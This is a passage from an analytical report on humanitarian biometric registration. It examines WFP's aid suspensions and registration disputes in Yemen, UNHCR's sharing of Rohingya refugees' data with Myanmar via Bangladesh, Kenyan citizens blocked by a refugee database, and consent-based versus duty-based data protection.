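Independent researchers also saw some merit in the Houthis' concerns. In *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen*, an analysis for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Clausen and Martins (2021) accept that biometric records are more reliable than papers, which people can steal or alter, and that they help families who flee or have no documents. But they warn that anyone who stole or intercepted the data could endanger lives. The Houthis had alleged that WFP might be a front for intelligence work. Clausen and Martins think WFP's partnership with Palantir,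 an American data analysis company, made this allegation more credible. The partnership was a fair reason to ask who could see the records, though it is not evidence of spying in Yemen. *Piloting Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen*, a separate policy brief by Clausen (2021), describes the case as a tension between making aid more transparent and respecting privacy.

The Houthis' alternatives were weaker than their objections. A recipient can lend or lose a card, or have it taken. Cash would have removed the need to move sacks of flour, but a partner can invent names for cash payments too. Putting a Sana'a agency in charge would have given the register to authorities whose associates had diverted the food. Elizabeth Dickinson, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Devex that the Houthis had diverted aid to their fighters or sold it, though she added that both sides in the war had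 misused aid (Welsh, 2019, *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen*).

Neither WFP nor the Houthis proposed asking recipients who should hold their fingerprints, although people who needed the food could hardly refuse a scan.

### Withholding food to obtain controls

On 20 June 2019, WFP stopped general food distributions in the city of Sana'a. WFP's *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen* calls the decision a last resort and sets two conditions for resuming: an independent exercise to identify recipients, and a biometric registration system. WFP continued its nutrition programmes for malnourished children and for pregnant and nursing mothers.

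WFP rightly argued that diversion had undermined "our accountability to those we help". An agency cannot answer for food it has lost track of. But the suspension hurt families who had no say in the negotiations. "Both before and after this decision, civilians have been on the losing end," Dickinson told Welsh.

Alan Gelb of the Center for Global Development, a research institute, told Welsh that withholding aid is right if none of it would reach people without the system. He found the choice harder if, say, half of it gets through. A simple calculation shows how much the share matters. Let d be the share of food that someone diverts, c the share diverted once the new controls work, and T the length of the suspension in months. The suspension costs recipients (1 − d)T months of rations. Afterwards they gain d − c of a ration each month, so they break even after:

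(1 − d)T / (d − c) months

If half the food was going missing and the controls cut that to 10%, recipients would recover the loss from a two-month suspension in two and a half months. If the controls cut losses from 10% to 2%, recovery would take almost two years. If the controls are never introduced, c equals d and recipients never recover. These percentages are invented, and Gelb's figure of half was also hypothetical. The formula also makes suspension look better than it is, because it treats a ration next year as equal to one today, though a hungry child may suffer lasting harm in between.

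The pressure seemed to work at first. In early August 2019 the two sides signed a technical annex to a preliminary agreement. WFP announced that it would resume distributions in Sana'a the following week and introduce biometric registration for 9 million people in Houthi areas, according to Ajel News' *World Food Programme to resume food aid in Yemen's Sanaa* (2019).

### From 9 million people to 60,000

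Six months later, registration had still not started in Houthi areas. A Houthi official again said that WFP could not legally demand control of the data, according to Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen*, which cites Reuters. Aid agencies said that working conditions had worsened since the agreement.

The two sides then tried a compromise over where to keep the records. Under an agreement from February 2020, WFP set up and tested a joint data centre for the north. The Houthis also wanted recipients' data kept inside Yemen, and WFP's auditors later listed these "onerous" localisation requirements among the causes of delay. Keeping the data in the country partly meets a legal objection about sovereignty, but it protects recipients only if the local authorities cannot open the records. An armed group can more easily seize a server in territory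 it controls.

In June 2021 WFP finished a pilot that registered about 60,000 people, less than 1% of the 9.6 million it planned to enrol in the north. When the auditors visited in May 2022, the Houthis had still not approved the larger plan.

WFP collected the pilot's biometric data without completing a privacy impact assessment for the north. Such an assessment sets out how data could leak or cause harm, and how the agency will prevent this. The auditors attributed the omission partly to the authorities' restrictions on data collection. WFP carried out an assessment in 2023, but according to WFP's 2025 audit, that assessment relied on data from 2018, set no clear timeline for reducing the risks and made nobody responsible for doing so.

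The 2019 suspension did almost nothing to advance biometric registration. WFP did strengthen other controls in those years that did not require fingerprints. It phoned recipients to ask whether their food had arrived, making 272,000 such calls in 2021, and it improved its complaint hotline.

### The pause of December 2023

By 2023 WFP was still using lists of recipients from 2018, and its funding was falling. It wanted to choose recipients in the north again and reduce their number from 9.5 million to 6.5 million. In December 2023, with no agreement on how to do this, WFP consulted its main donors and paused general food assistance for all 9.5 million. This account comes from *Corporate emergency evaluation of WFP's response in Yemen (2019–2024)* (WFP, 2025), which WFP commissioned from outside evaluators.

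That same month, the Houthis accepted the lower number in principle. Regular distributions did not begin to resume until July or August 2024, and then only gradually. WFP could not have afforded full rations for everyone, so the pause was not purely a bargaining tactic. But a shortage of money alone does not explain why most people received nothing instead of a reduced ration.

Severe food deprivation increased during the pause. In May 2024 WFP held a one-off distribution in priority districts of two northern governorates, Hajjah and Hodeidah. Its follow-up assessment found that food insecurity had fallen notably among the families it had helped. Later that summer, another emergency response reached 1.4 million people in 34 northern districts. WFP therefore chose areas and delivered food without first completing a new register for the whole north.

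The evaluators concluded that the old lists were unsustainable and that, once talks had failed, pausing aid was the only option left. They also found that WFP had not adequately protected especially vulnerable people or fully analysed how removing recipients would affect communities. They considered whether WFP could have kept feeding displaced people, though this might have angered other residents and the Houthis might have refused. The emergency distributions suggest that WFP could have provided an interim ration if the Houthis had permitted it and donors had paid for it.

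### A new register without biometrics

In April 2024 WFP began testing a new registration in three northern districts. The Houthis still would not allow biometrics, so staff recorded names and national identity documents. They registered new applicants as well as people on the old lists, and used ten criteria for including households and nine for excluding them. WFP also tried using lists drawn up by communities but discarded them. It estimated each household's vulnerability by applying statistical modelling to the registration data and its food security surveys, then checked the results with communities and local informants.

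The evaluators considered the approach effective but doubted whether WFP could carry it out for millions of people. Every member of a household had to come to the registration desk. This made it harder for people to register invented relatives, but Houthi rules restrict women's travel without a male guardian. A widow with no male relatives, who could be among those in greatest need, might therefore have been unable to register.

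WFP judged the pilot a success in August 2024. By early 2025 it had drafted an agreement to extend the registration to all 221 districts in the north, still without biometrics. In 2019 it had made biometric registration a condition for resuming food aid in Sana'a, but five years later it was prepared to accept names and documents as long as it could select recipients independently. Perhaps independent selection had always mattered more to WFP, or perhaps its bargaining position had weakened. The 2022 auditors had told the Yemen office to plan for the possibility that biometric registration would not go ahead, and the 2025 auditors found that it still had no such plan.

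After the pilot, WFP assured its donors that it could now identify the most vulnerable households impartially, but the donors did not provide enough money to resume food aid at scale. People in the north had gone without food aid while WFP negotiated a better register, and most of that aid did not return after the register's successful trial.

### Detentions and the closure in the north

In June 2024 the Houthis detained 13 United Nations employees, one of them from WFP. In January 2025 they detained eight more, seven of them from WFP, and in February a WFP employee died in detention. WFP then put the northern registration on hold. The auditors also attribute this decision to severe funding shortages and a stop order from the United States.

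WFP still completed a second round of targeted emergency food aid in the north in late August 2025, according to its *Situation Report #8* (WFP, 2025). It suspended all its activities there from September, after the Houthis detained more staff and seized offices, according to its review of the year. Nine further arrests on 18 December brought the number of detained WFP employees to 38.

In January 2026 a UN official told the news agency AFP that WFP would end the contracts of all 365 staff in Houthi areas from the end of March. The official blamed the arrests and the lack of funds, according to L'Orient Today's *WFP terminates all staff contracts in Yemen*. The Houthis had presented the arrests as a campaign against Israeli spies, and the United Nations rejected the accusation. All 38 of the arrested WFP employees were still in detention in mid-May.

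The dispute over biometrics did not directly cause the closure. FEWS NET (2025), a famine forecasting service, had expected no food aid in Houthi areas even before the announcement, citing WFP's suspension and the designation of the Houthis as a foreign terrorist organisation. But the seizure of WFP's offices is relevant to the old argument about storing data in Yemen, because encryption and passwords may not protect recipients if the authorities hold both the computers and the employees who can unlock them.

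### What a fingerprint can check

WFP said in 2019 that biometrics would ensure that food reached "the most deserving people". A fingerprint can show that the person collecting the food is the one on the list, but not whether she should be on it or whether a hungrier neighbour should have had her place.

| Problem | Would a biometric check catch it? |
|---|---|
| One person registers twice | Yes, once staff have reviewed the match |
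| A partner adds invented names | Usually, because a real person has to appear for each name |
| A partner sells food and reports that it gave it out | Yes, if recipients are scanned at every distribution |
| Food disappears between the port and the distribution point | Only indirectly, when too little arrives |
| An official puts friends on the list | No |
| A displaced family never gets onto the list | No |
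| Armed men take the food from a family afterwards | No |

The checks in the first three rows are useful against the kind of diversion that WFP discovered in 2018. Transport is a separate weakness. In 2021 about half of WFP's food in Yemen went straight from mills and ports to distribution points, and WFP sometimes had little oversight of it on the way. The Houthis also restricted satellite tracking devices, so WFP had to build a tracking system that worked without the devices.

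An invented example shows how biometric registration affects the two kinds of targeting error. Suppose 1,000 households in a district qualify for food and the list has 1,000 entries: 700 for households that qualify, 200 for households that do not, and 100 that are duplicates or made-up households. The exclusion error is 30%, because 300 qualifying households are not on the list. Biometric registration removes the 100 false entries, so the share of entries that should not be there falls from 30% to 22%, but the exclusion error stays at 30%. Giving the 100 spare rations to qualifying households that were left out would reduce it to 20%, but somebody would first have to find those households.

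In government-held areas, WFP had taken biometric data from 2.3 million people by the end of 2021, yet it kept using the lists from 2018. WFP evaluators heard in every front-line district they consulted that newly displaced people were missing from these lists. These families often received one emergency distribution and then no regular food. In Al Makha, on the Red Sea, local officials said that the number of displaced people who needed food had risen from 100,000 to 200,000 since 2019, while WFP was helping about 50,000 people in the district. The officials had an interest in getting more aid, but WFP staff confirmed that providing lasting support for displaced people was a problem.

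Even the checks that biometrics can make depend on people to review the results. In early 2025, 55,035 biometric records in WFP's Aden office, about 5% of the total, were awaiting review as possible duplicates. Until someone reviews them, WFP cannot tell fraud from clerical mistakes or false matches. For records without biometrics, WFP searched for similar names and details, then sent lists of possible duplicates to its partner organisations to resolve. WFP's auditors could not examine how the partners decided because no one had kept a systematic record. Partners were judging entries on lists they had helped to manage, even though the dispute had begun with distrust of a partner.

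Other records had problems too. SCOPE held more than 5 million active entries for government-held areas, although the office had registered only 3 million people there for general food assistance. The office recognised five kinds of identity document, but the system contained 70. In the system, 28,679 people had more than one identity number and 4,264 had none. Some staff accounts had powers over registration, enrolment and distribution that WFP should have kept separate to prevent fraud. As in Kenya, deleting every irregular entry would risk removing real families.

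About one million of the 4.5 million people in SCOPE who received general food assistance in 2024 had given biometric data.

### Halving the list in government-held areas

WFP first tried to shorten its list of food aid recipients in southern Yemen in 2024. It collected new information on 3.6 million existing recipients and planned to keep 2.5 million of them. After security problems and protests from communities and several governorates, it kept 3.4 million. WFP's own analysts found high rates of both inclusion and exclusion error.

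According to the WFP evaluation, the office concentrated on re-examining people who were already on the list. This made it almost inevitable that some eligible families would be left out, because reviewing a list can remove families who no longer qualify but cannot find those who were never registered.

For its next attempt, WFP revived a task force from 2023 to address these exclusions and planned to involve communities more closely. Its staff had collected data from 141,000 households in 15 districts by autumn 2025, according to WFP's report on October. By mid-December they had finished in 32 districts and were working in ten more. WFP announced in its *Country Brief* for May 2026 that the exercise was complete. The dataset covers more than 1.5 million people, and WFP (2026) calls it one of the most comprehensive humanitarian datasets collected in Yemen in recent years.

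The new targeted programme began in February 2026 and cut the number of recipients from 3.4 million to 1.7 million. WFP attributes the cut to a lack of money. The new data helped determine who would stay on the list but did not show that 1.7 million people had stopped needing food. In November 2025, 61% of households across Yemen could not meet their minimum food needs.

Much of the selection also took place before anyone compared households. The programme covers only the 53 districts with emergency levels of hunger, out of 118 in government-held areas. Concentrating on the hungriest districts is a reasonable way to ration scarce food, but a destitute family in one of the other 65 districts could not qualify, however accurate its record, and an appeal about its circumstances would not help.

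Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hunger Worsens in Yemen's Houthi-Controlled Areas, Ports Lose $1.4 Billion* reports that monitoring in April and May 2026 found a significant improvement among recipients. This is evidence that the food helped those who got it, but to judge the selection, WFP would also have to monitor the people it removed. WFP has begun evaluating how accurately the programme finds the most vulnerable people. The result will depend on how the evaluators treat families who needed food but lost it because of funding shortages, since WFP's usual error rate doesn't count people whom the agency excludes by design.

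WFP also wants to use the register for more than food aid. Its reply to the evaluation, *Management response to the recommendations in the summary report* (2025), includes a plan to work with the World Bank and UNICEF and make recipients' data available for social protection programmes. Sharing the data could spare families another registration, but it would also give more organisations access to information that people had provided to get food. Under the same plan, WFP would review its lists of recipients every three years.

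In September 2026, Houthi fighters seized the Red Sea coast and more than 120,000 people fled to other parts of Yemen, according to *World Food Programme ramps up response in Yemen as hunger fears escalate* (Slodkowski, 2026). Later that autumn, WFP warned that fighting had cut off aid to 800,000 people in the city of Taiz and other areas. Some of the households WFP had just surveyed were in Hodeidah governorate, on the same coast, so they may now be displaced or living under the Houthis. A register that was accurate in May could therefore be wrong by October about where many people live and what they need.

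WFP also had less capacity to help people in a sudden emergency. Short of money, it had cut the 2026 target for its rapid response scheme from 500,000 people to 210,000. It has since expanded emergency aid, and in October it helped about two million people in government-held areas through all its programmes, according to the Yemeni news report *مساعدات أممية لنحو مليوني شخص في اليمن خلال شهر واحد* (المنتصف نت, 2026).

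### The complaint line

WFP has run a free hotline in Yemen since 2016. In 2022, its auditors found that operators had been trained to tell callers who were not on the list that WFP used standard criteria, and then to end the call. A family wrongly left out could hear how selection worked, but its call did not lead to a review of its case.

During the pause, calls to the line rose from 242,000 in 2023 to more than 427,000 in 2024. At the end of 2024, 52,650 cases were still open, a quarter of them about targeting and registration. Of the 15,655 open cases that WFP had marked as high priority, about 15,000 had been waiting for more than 90 days. When WFP auditors tested how quickly staff resolved high-priority cases, the average was 17 days, but that average leaves out cases that were still unresolved.

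Access to the hotline was also unequal. Women made only 20% to 25% of the calls. At one school the evaluators met nine mothers and one father, and only the father knew about the hotline. People could also complain to partner organisations, but WFP did not see complaints made to the partners' own phone lines. A recipient who suspected a partner of stealing food might not have wanted to report it to that partner.

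By the autumn of 2025 the complaints mechanism had stopped working because of the problems in the north, according to WFP's report for October. WFP's *Situation Report #11* (2025) still lists it as non-functional on 22 December. During those months, WFP was registering families in the south for a programme that would drop half of its recipients. Staff could still hear objections in person, and WFP planned to use partners' help desks. But families in government-held areas had lost the main channel for complaining directly to WFP while it was deciding whether they would continue to receive food aid.

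### Who spoke for recipients

WFP claimed to be protecting hungry families from theft, but it also needed to reassure donors who wanted proof that food was reaching the right people. The Houthis, who claimed to be protecting Yemenis' data from foreigners, also wanted to supervise an operation that fed millions of people in their territory.

Recipients' views are recorded mainly through surveys and group discussions. The WFP evaluators held 28 discussions with 345 people, including five groups of people who did not receive aid. All of these took place in government-held areas because the evaluators could not consult communities in the north, so none included any of the 9.5 million people affected by the pause. WFP's regular phone surveys shrank from 114,000 calls in 2023 to interviews with 11,833 people in 2024, because the pause had reduced the number of recipients to call. WFP's routine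 monitoring largely stopped covering people who lost food aid, though it separately assessed how the pause affected hunger in the north.

The people whom the evaluators did reach accepted that some families in need were missing from the lists, but strongly opposed removing others to make room. The evaluators interpreted this as a failure to accept that resources were limited. Yemeni communities often share food aid, however, so it may also have been a considered preference, like the one many refugees in Kakuma expressed for equal rations.

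In early May 2026, WFP held a workshop in Taiz governorate with local authorities, partner organisations and representatives of community committees to discuss the lessons of the new registration. WFP does not mention inviting any of the families who had just lost their rations.

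## Bangladesh and Kenya: aid registers reused by governments

Governments in Bangladesh and Kenya used refugee registers for purposes other than aid, whereas the Houthis and WFP in Yemen argued over what might happen to recipients' data. Bangladesh sent the details of more than 800,000 Rohingya refugees to Myanmar, the country they had fled. Kenya checked citizens who applied for identity cards against its refugee register and turned down those it found there. Both registers are databases with fingerprint matching. They do not estimate poverty, and officials or fixed rules determine what happens after a match.

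### One registration for aid and for return

Myanmar effectively denies citizenship to the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in the west of the country. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh after Myanmar's army began a crackdown in August 2017. The Bangladeshi government started registering them that year, while UNHCR helped with a separate count of families. According to Forced Migration Review, the 2018 plan for the aid response called for "a unified database" with biometric data on the whole refugee population, partly to stop people manipulating recipient lists.

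Bangladesh also needed more detail about refugees' families and home villages than it had collected, because it had agreed with Myanmar in November 2017 to vet refugees before Myanmar decided who could return. UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018, and their joint registration began that June. Staff recorded each family's members, place of origin and relatives abroad, and took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Refugees over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed to get food, health care and other services. This account comes from Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021).

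UNHCR had its own reason to support checks by Myanmar. Most Rohingya had no papers proving where they came from, so a record of their home village could support a later claim to return. UNHCR says its officers asked refugees separately whether aid partners in Bangladesh could have their data and whether Bangladesh could pass the data to Myanmar. A refugee could say no to the second question and still get the card.

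### What refugees remembered

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees between September 2020 and March 2021, along with 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers. Of the refugees, 23 said that UNHCR staff had told them to register for the Smart Card and had not mentioned Myanmar. The other said an officer did ask for his consent, but added: "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card."

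The refugees said they had answered questions in their own language while an officer typed, and had signed nothing. They received a printed receipt in English, which only three of the 24 could read. It had a box marked "yes" or "no" for sharing data with Myanmar. One man read his receipt back at his tent and found "yes" ticked, though nobody had asked him.

UNHCR's public messages added to the confusion. In September 2018 one of its officers said on a Rohingya radio programme that the card was not linked to repatriation. He mentioned that Bangladesh would tell Myanmar who people were and which village they came from, but did not explain that Myanmar would use this to decide who could return, or that Bangladesh would also send photographs and thumbprints.

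The interviews cannot show how often officers skipped the question, because the sample was far from typical. Myanmar had cleared 21 of the 24 interviewees for return, compared with about 5% of everyone on the lists. But this makes the interviews stronger evidence against UNHCR's account. If Bangladesh had sent only the details of people who agreed, all 21 should have remembered agreeing, but at most one did.

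### UNHCR's reply

UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) describes a much more careful process, in which staff counselled refugees in their own languages, asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, and confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking signatures. It says families who refused still received the same aid. UNHCR had also told Human Rights Watch that the vast majority agreed, but did not say how many refused. UNHCR accepted that a fuller explanation might have helped some people.

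An independent reviewer could settle much of this by interviewing the people named on a random sample of the signed forms. The published numbers allow only a rough check. By early 2021 Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, when UNHCR counted about 880,000 refugees in Bangladesh. Either very few people had refused, or Bangladesh had sent the names of people who refused. Very few refusals would be surprising, because refugees had protested against the registration in late 2018, partly because they feared it would lead to forced returns.

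UNHCR's policy also required the agency to do a data protection impact assessment before agreeing to a potentially harmful transfer. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had carried out several risk assessments but not a "full-fledged" one. Human Rights Watch found no sign that these assessments considered Bangladesh's forced returns of Rohingya in the 1970s and 1990s.

UNHCR's handbook warns against linking registration with repatriation, because refugees may think they have to sign up to return in order to get help. UNHCR replied that this rule covers signing up to return, not checks on who is eligible, but refugees who are registering could hardly be expected to see the difference.

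### What Myanmar did with the names

All 21 refugees whom Myanmar had cleared to return hid in other camps when they found out. Bangladesh did not force any of them back. UNHCR interviewed people on the cleared lists, and almost all declined to return. UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm from the data sharing, but having to hide harmed these refugees.

Bangladesh submitted the lists in six batches between 2018 and 2020, according to Fidelity's *Myanmar confirms 180,000 Rohingya refugees eligible for return, says Bangladesh*, a Reuters report. In February 2021 the army that had driven out the Rohingya overthrew Myanmar's elected government. The coup changed the risk in a way that nobody could have consented to in 2018, and a refugee who withdrew consent afterward could not have got the data back.

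Myanmar has continued to check the names. It had cleared about 42,000 people by early 2021 and 180,000 by April 2025. The Pioneer's *Over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation as exodus enters 9 year* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the position at the end of July 2026:

| Myanmar's finding | People |
|---|---|
| Former residents of Rakhine | 308,797 |
| Could not be verified | 113,507 |
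| Involved in what Myanmar calls terrorist activities | 4,241 |
| Not yet checked | 402,279 |
| Total on Bangladesh's list | 828,824 |

The transfer may have achieved what UNHCR hoped for the 308,797 people who Myanmar now accepts lived there. Myanmar has not recognised them as citizens, and says returns must wait until Rakhine is more secure. The 113,507 people who failed the check may be worse off than before if Myanmar treats that failure as proof that they never lived there. The 4,241 people accused of terrorism face the most obvious danger, because the government that accused them is the one that would receive them. They have no apparent way to see the evidence or challenge it.

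### Losing food for refusing a scan

In its 2021 statement, UNHCR said that people could refuse to share data with Myanmar and keep their aid. That choice did not extend to giving fingerprints. In May 2023, UNHCR and the government announced a mandatory update of records in Nayapara and Kutupalong, two older camps where some families had lived since the early 1990s. Everyone aged five and over had to provide fingerprints and iris scans. About 300 to 400 families refused and lost their food and cooking fuel, according to The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025). UNHCR confirmed in a letter of 17 March 2025 that it could not assist people without biometric registration.

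The families worried that Bangladeshi or Myanmar authorities could get their data. They said they had never received proper consent forms in Bangla or Rohingya. Many refugees also disliked the new identity cards because the cards left out the word "Rohingya". The families held a sit-in, wrote to officials and complained to four United Nations human rights experts.

According to Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list*, UNHCR said it had counselled the families, reviewed their objections and found no special risk that prevented them from registering. It said clinics and schools remained open to them and they could still register at any time. But Mohammed Iqbal, a refugee in Kutupalong, told The Diplomat that clinics had turned away people who showed their old papers.

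UNHCR added that it does not share Rohingya biometric data with Myanmar. This is consistent with the earlier transfer, because Bangladesh sent the data. But the statement offers refugees little comfort, because UNHCR cannot promise what a government will do with its own copy.

UNHCR defended the requirement as a protection against fraud when money was short. At five people per family, the 400 families would be about 2,000 people, or 0.2% of the 1.13 million refugees whose biometrics UNHCR and the government held, so checking them another way would have cost little. A general exemption could attract people who wanted to register twice, but families who had lived in the same camps for thirty years should have been fairly easy to identify from existing records.

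### Wider government access in 2026

Bangladeshi officials could already use parts of UNHCR's system, and their access is now expanding. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists seven bodies that will use a new government database of refugees' basic details, photographs and fingerprints: the ministries of foreign affairs, home affairs and disaster management, the refugee commissioner's office, the Election Commission, the passport department and the telecoms regulator. UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* gives 2026 as the start date. The existing joint register held records on 1,189,213 people in March, according to UNHCR's *Quarterly Protection & Solutions Report* (2026).

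The new arrangement covers refugees automatically. If they refuse to let UNHCR and the government process their data, they may lose their registration and, with it, their protection and aid.

Some of the new uses of the register could help refugees, such as letting them buy SIM cards legally. Others are meant to catch refugees doing things they aren't allowed to do. For example, Bangladesh's Election Commission wants to compare the fingerprints of people registering to vote with those of refugees, who are not entitled to vote. UNHCR agreed to this in March 2025 but had not given the Commission access by August, according to bdnews24.com's *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025).

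Such a search would also wrongly flag some Bangladeshi citizens. If the system wrongly matched two people once in every billion comparisons (an invented rate), checking a million citizens against 1,189,213 refugee records would produce about 1,200 false matches. Each of those citizens would need a quick way to prove that the match was wrong.

UNHCR says that Bangladesh has promised not to pass the data to Myanmar. But according to the privacy notice, the 2018 agreement already barred UNHCR and Bangladesh from doing so unless UNHCR judged conditions suitable for return and the refugee had decided to go. Bangladesh sent Myanmar more than 800,000 names while UNHCR considered conditions unsuitable. Either the agreement made an exception for eligibility checks or it failed to stop Bangladesh. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it could not release the agreement without the government's permission,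 so refugees cannot judge how well the new promise would protect them.

### Kenyan citizens in the refugee database

Kenya has run a similar check for years. Everyone must apply for a national identity card at 18, and officials compare each applicant's details and fingerprints with the list of refugees. If they find a match, they refuse the card.

Many of the people they found were citizens. During the droughts of the 1990s and later, Kenyan Somali families in the north-east went to refugee camps for food and registered as refugees. "We came to the camp after our 50 cows died," said one man, whose parents had taken him there when he was eight. Some families stayed only a few hours. Human Rights Watch (2025) estimates that about 40,000 Kenyans were affected, including many who were children when adults registered them.

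The fingerprint matches may all have been correct, but they showed only that an applicant had once registered as a refugee, not that she was a foreigner. Before biometrics, that registration might not have affected her later.

UNHCR registered refugees for Kenya's government until 2014 and began storing fingerprint images after 2007. It says the National Registration Bureau took its own fingerprints in parallel, which makes it hard to know whose records led to a particular refusal. When the government took over registration in 2016, UNHCR gave it access to the UNHCR database without taking further steps to tell the people in it. UNHCR had no procedure for people to have their records removed.

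Human Rights Watch interviewed 16 people whom the government had refused identity cards. None could open a bank account, buy a SIM card or work legally. One man finished a technology course in Nairobi but could not graduate, because he needed an identity card to rent the gown. Police at a checkpoint detained a man and a woman who were on their way to tell members of parliament about the problem.

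The government recognised the mistake and began vetting applicants in 2015 and again in 2019. By 2021 its committees had cleared 14,762 people in Garissa county and more than 4,500 in neighbouring Wajir, according to the people who later sued. But the government left their names in the refugee database. Sahal Abdi Amin's uncle had registered him at a camp in 2003, when he was eight. Amin received a clearance letter in August 2020 but still could not get a card.

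In August 2021 he and two others sued with Haki na Sheria, a Kenyan legal aid group. The government replied that people who had lied to get aid were responsible for their own trouble. It also cited a 2014 case in which a court had refused similar requests. In January 2022 the government gave cards to some of those affected, but most had to wait for a ruling.

The High Court in Garissa ruled on 21 January 2025 in *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (Kenya Law, 2025). Judge J. N. Onyiego held that registering as a refugee cannot take away someone's citizenship by birth, and that hunger had forced these families to register. He gave the government 60 days to remove from the refugee database everyone it had already cleared, and six months to set up or revive its vetting committees and start vetting the others. He declined to declare people citizens before they had been vetted,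 so they still depended on the stalled vetting process, which the petitioners said could require applicants to produce their grandparents' identity cards.

The court did not find fault with the data sharing. UNHCR took no part in the case, and the judge found that the petitioners had not proved a specific breach. He compared UNHCR and the refugee department to "twin brothers or sisters" who share information for planning. He also excluded expert evidence from the campaign group Privacy International because nobody had asked the court's permission to submit it. The petitioners won back their rights as citizens but did not establish that UNHCR should have asked or warned them before sharing their records.

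### Consent when the alternative is hunger

Consent is valid only if a person knows what will happen to her data, can refuse without losing something she needs, and is free to change her mind. UNHCR's 2015 policy requires consent to be "freely given, specific and informed". The Kenyan families did not know that registering for food could prevent a child from getting an identity card years later, and they had no way to undo the registration. In Togo, the programme scored people's phone records before they had applied.

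Hunger undermines consent even when the agency explains everything. If a family must give its data to get aid, it will agree whenever the value of the aid to the family outweighs the harm it expects from sharing the data. A family with no food needs the aid so badly that it may agree even if it expects serious harm. If the family will get the aid either way, it will agree only if sharing the data brings some separate benefit that outweighs the expected harm.

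Near-universal agreement is therefore weak evidence of consent when people think they must agree to get food. This is the main weakness in UNHCR's defence of the Rohingya registration. Even if officers asked everyone and refusal carried no penalty, refugees who thought they would lose food by refusing were not choosing freely.

Desperate people often make valid choices, as when a patient consents to an operation because she will die without it. This comparison works better for information that an agency needs to provide aid, such as the size of a family or the weight of a malnourished child, than for fingerprints, which do not help feed anyone the way an operation saves a patient. *Facilitating innovation, ensuring protection*, an article by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out that agencies have long distributed aid without biometrics. The ICRC, which works mainly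 in armed conflicts, concludes that in many emergencies consent is not a valid legal basis for using people's data.

### The harm of collecting too little

Refusing to collect any data would also lead to deaths. An agency with no list of recipients may miss whole families, and a dishonest partner can steal aid more easily, as WFP found in Yemen. Registration helps UNHCR reunite lost children with their parents, and it can protect refugees from arrest or forced return. In early 2026 UNHCR listed delays in biometric identification among the obstacles to justice in the Rohingya camps.

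Critics of the Rohingya registration accept much of this. Lama Fakih of Human Rights Watch said agencies obviously need to collect and share some data. But her organisation doubts that issuing identity cards requires fingerprints and facial images, and wants UNHCR to keep registration for aid separate from any checks on return.

The Kenyan case shows that stricter checks could also do harm. The judge said that registration staff should have identified the real refugees. If staff had then turned everyone else away, they would have sent hungry Kenyan children home without food. They could instead have fed the children and their families and recorded them as local people in need.

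### Duties instead of consent

An agency can use data without consent if it has another legal basis, such as its official mandate or a person's vital interests. This puts more responsibility on the agency than consent would. It has to show that each piece of information is necessary rather than convenient, assess the risks, explain how it will use the data, and consider objections. By this standard, UNHCR could justify recording a refugee's family size to plan food aid, but it would struggle to justify letting Bangladesh send her photograph to Myanmar before she had decided to return.

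UNHCR's current privacy notice for Bangladesh already cites the agency's mandate, along with public order and security, as grounds for using personal data, instead of consent. This is more honest than a tick box that refugees feel unable to refuse. Refugees also have a right to object under the notice, but using it may end their aid, so it is of little use to a family that depends on rations.

The ICRC's biometrics policy (2019) has a stronger rule. The ICRC will not make biometric data a condition of its services, and if a person objects, staff must provide the same service without the data. For food aid, this could mean checking a photograph or a paper card.

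### Fingerprints on a card

The ICRC policy also allows staff to store a recipient's biometric data on a card that she keeps, but it bars the ICRC from holding a database of such data. If she changes her mind, she can return or destroy the card. This leaves no central database for a government to demand or hackers to steal. A central register can leak, as one for food aid in Gaza did in 2026.

The ICRC pays for this protection by giving up biometric searches for duplicates, as Swissinfo notes.

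| Identity check | Can it find duplicates? | Can a person take back her biometrics? | What could a government demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central biometric register | Yes, after staff review matches | Only if everyone with a copy deletes it | Names and biometrics |
| Biometrics on the holder's card | Only by comparing names and other details | Yes, by destroying the card | Names and other details |
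| Papers and photographs | Some, by comparing details | The agency takes no fingerprints or iris scans | Names and any photographs on file |

A card would have solved only part of the problem in either country. Bangladesh sent names and family details, as well as thumbprints, to Myanmar. In Kenya, the National Registration Bureau had its own fingerprint records, so it could still have refused people even if UNHCR had kept none.

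The ICRC restricts when it shares the biometric data it does hold, such as samples used to identify the dead, with governments. A transfer must serve someone's vital interest and help the authority meet a humanitarian obligation. The ICRC must first assess the risks, and the person whose data would be shared must know about the transfer and not object, unless she is missing or dead. The government must also promise in writing to use the data only for that purpose. The Rohingya transfer would probably have failed the vital interest test, since most refugees did not want to return and UNHCR did not consider it safe.

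UNHCR could not simply copy the whole policy, because it often registers refugees jointly with a government, which needs to know who is in the country. The ICRC can decide for itself which recipients' records to keep. But it has not permanently ruled out a central database. Hayes and Marelli (2023), who describe how the ICRC developed the policy, write that the ban applies "in the short term", and the ICRC reviews it at least every three years.

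UNHCR could still use cards for people who object to a central register. The families in Nayapara and Kutupalong could then prove who they are at each food distribution without adding their fingerprints to a database open to seven government bodies.

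## The World Food Programme: fraud checks, duplicate detection and Palantir

The World Food Programme (WFP) keeps the kind of central register that the ICRC avoids for its own aid. Its system, SCOPE, stores recipients' details and, in many countries, their fingerprints, so that staff can look for people who have registered more than once. SCOPE matches biometric data but does not estimate how poor anyone is. WFP runs a separate data platform, DOTS, on software from Palantir, the American data analysis company whose work for WFP had added to suspicion in Yemen. WFP and its critics disagree about whether recipients' data pass from SCOPE into DOTS.

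### From registration to reconciliation

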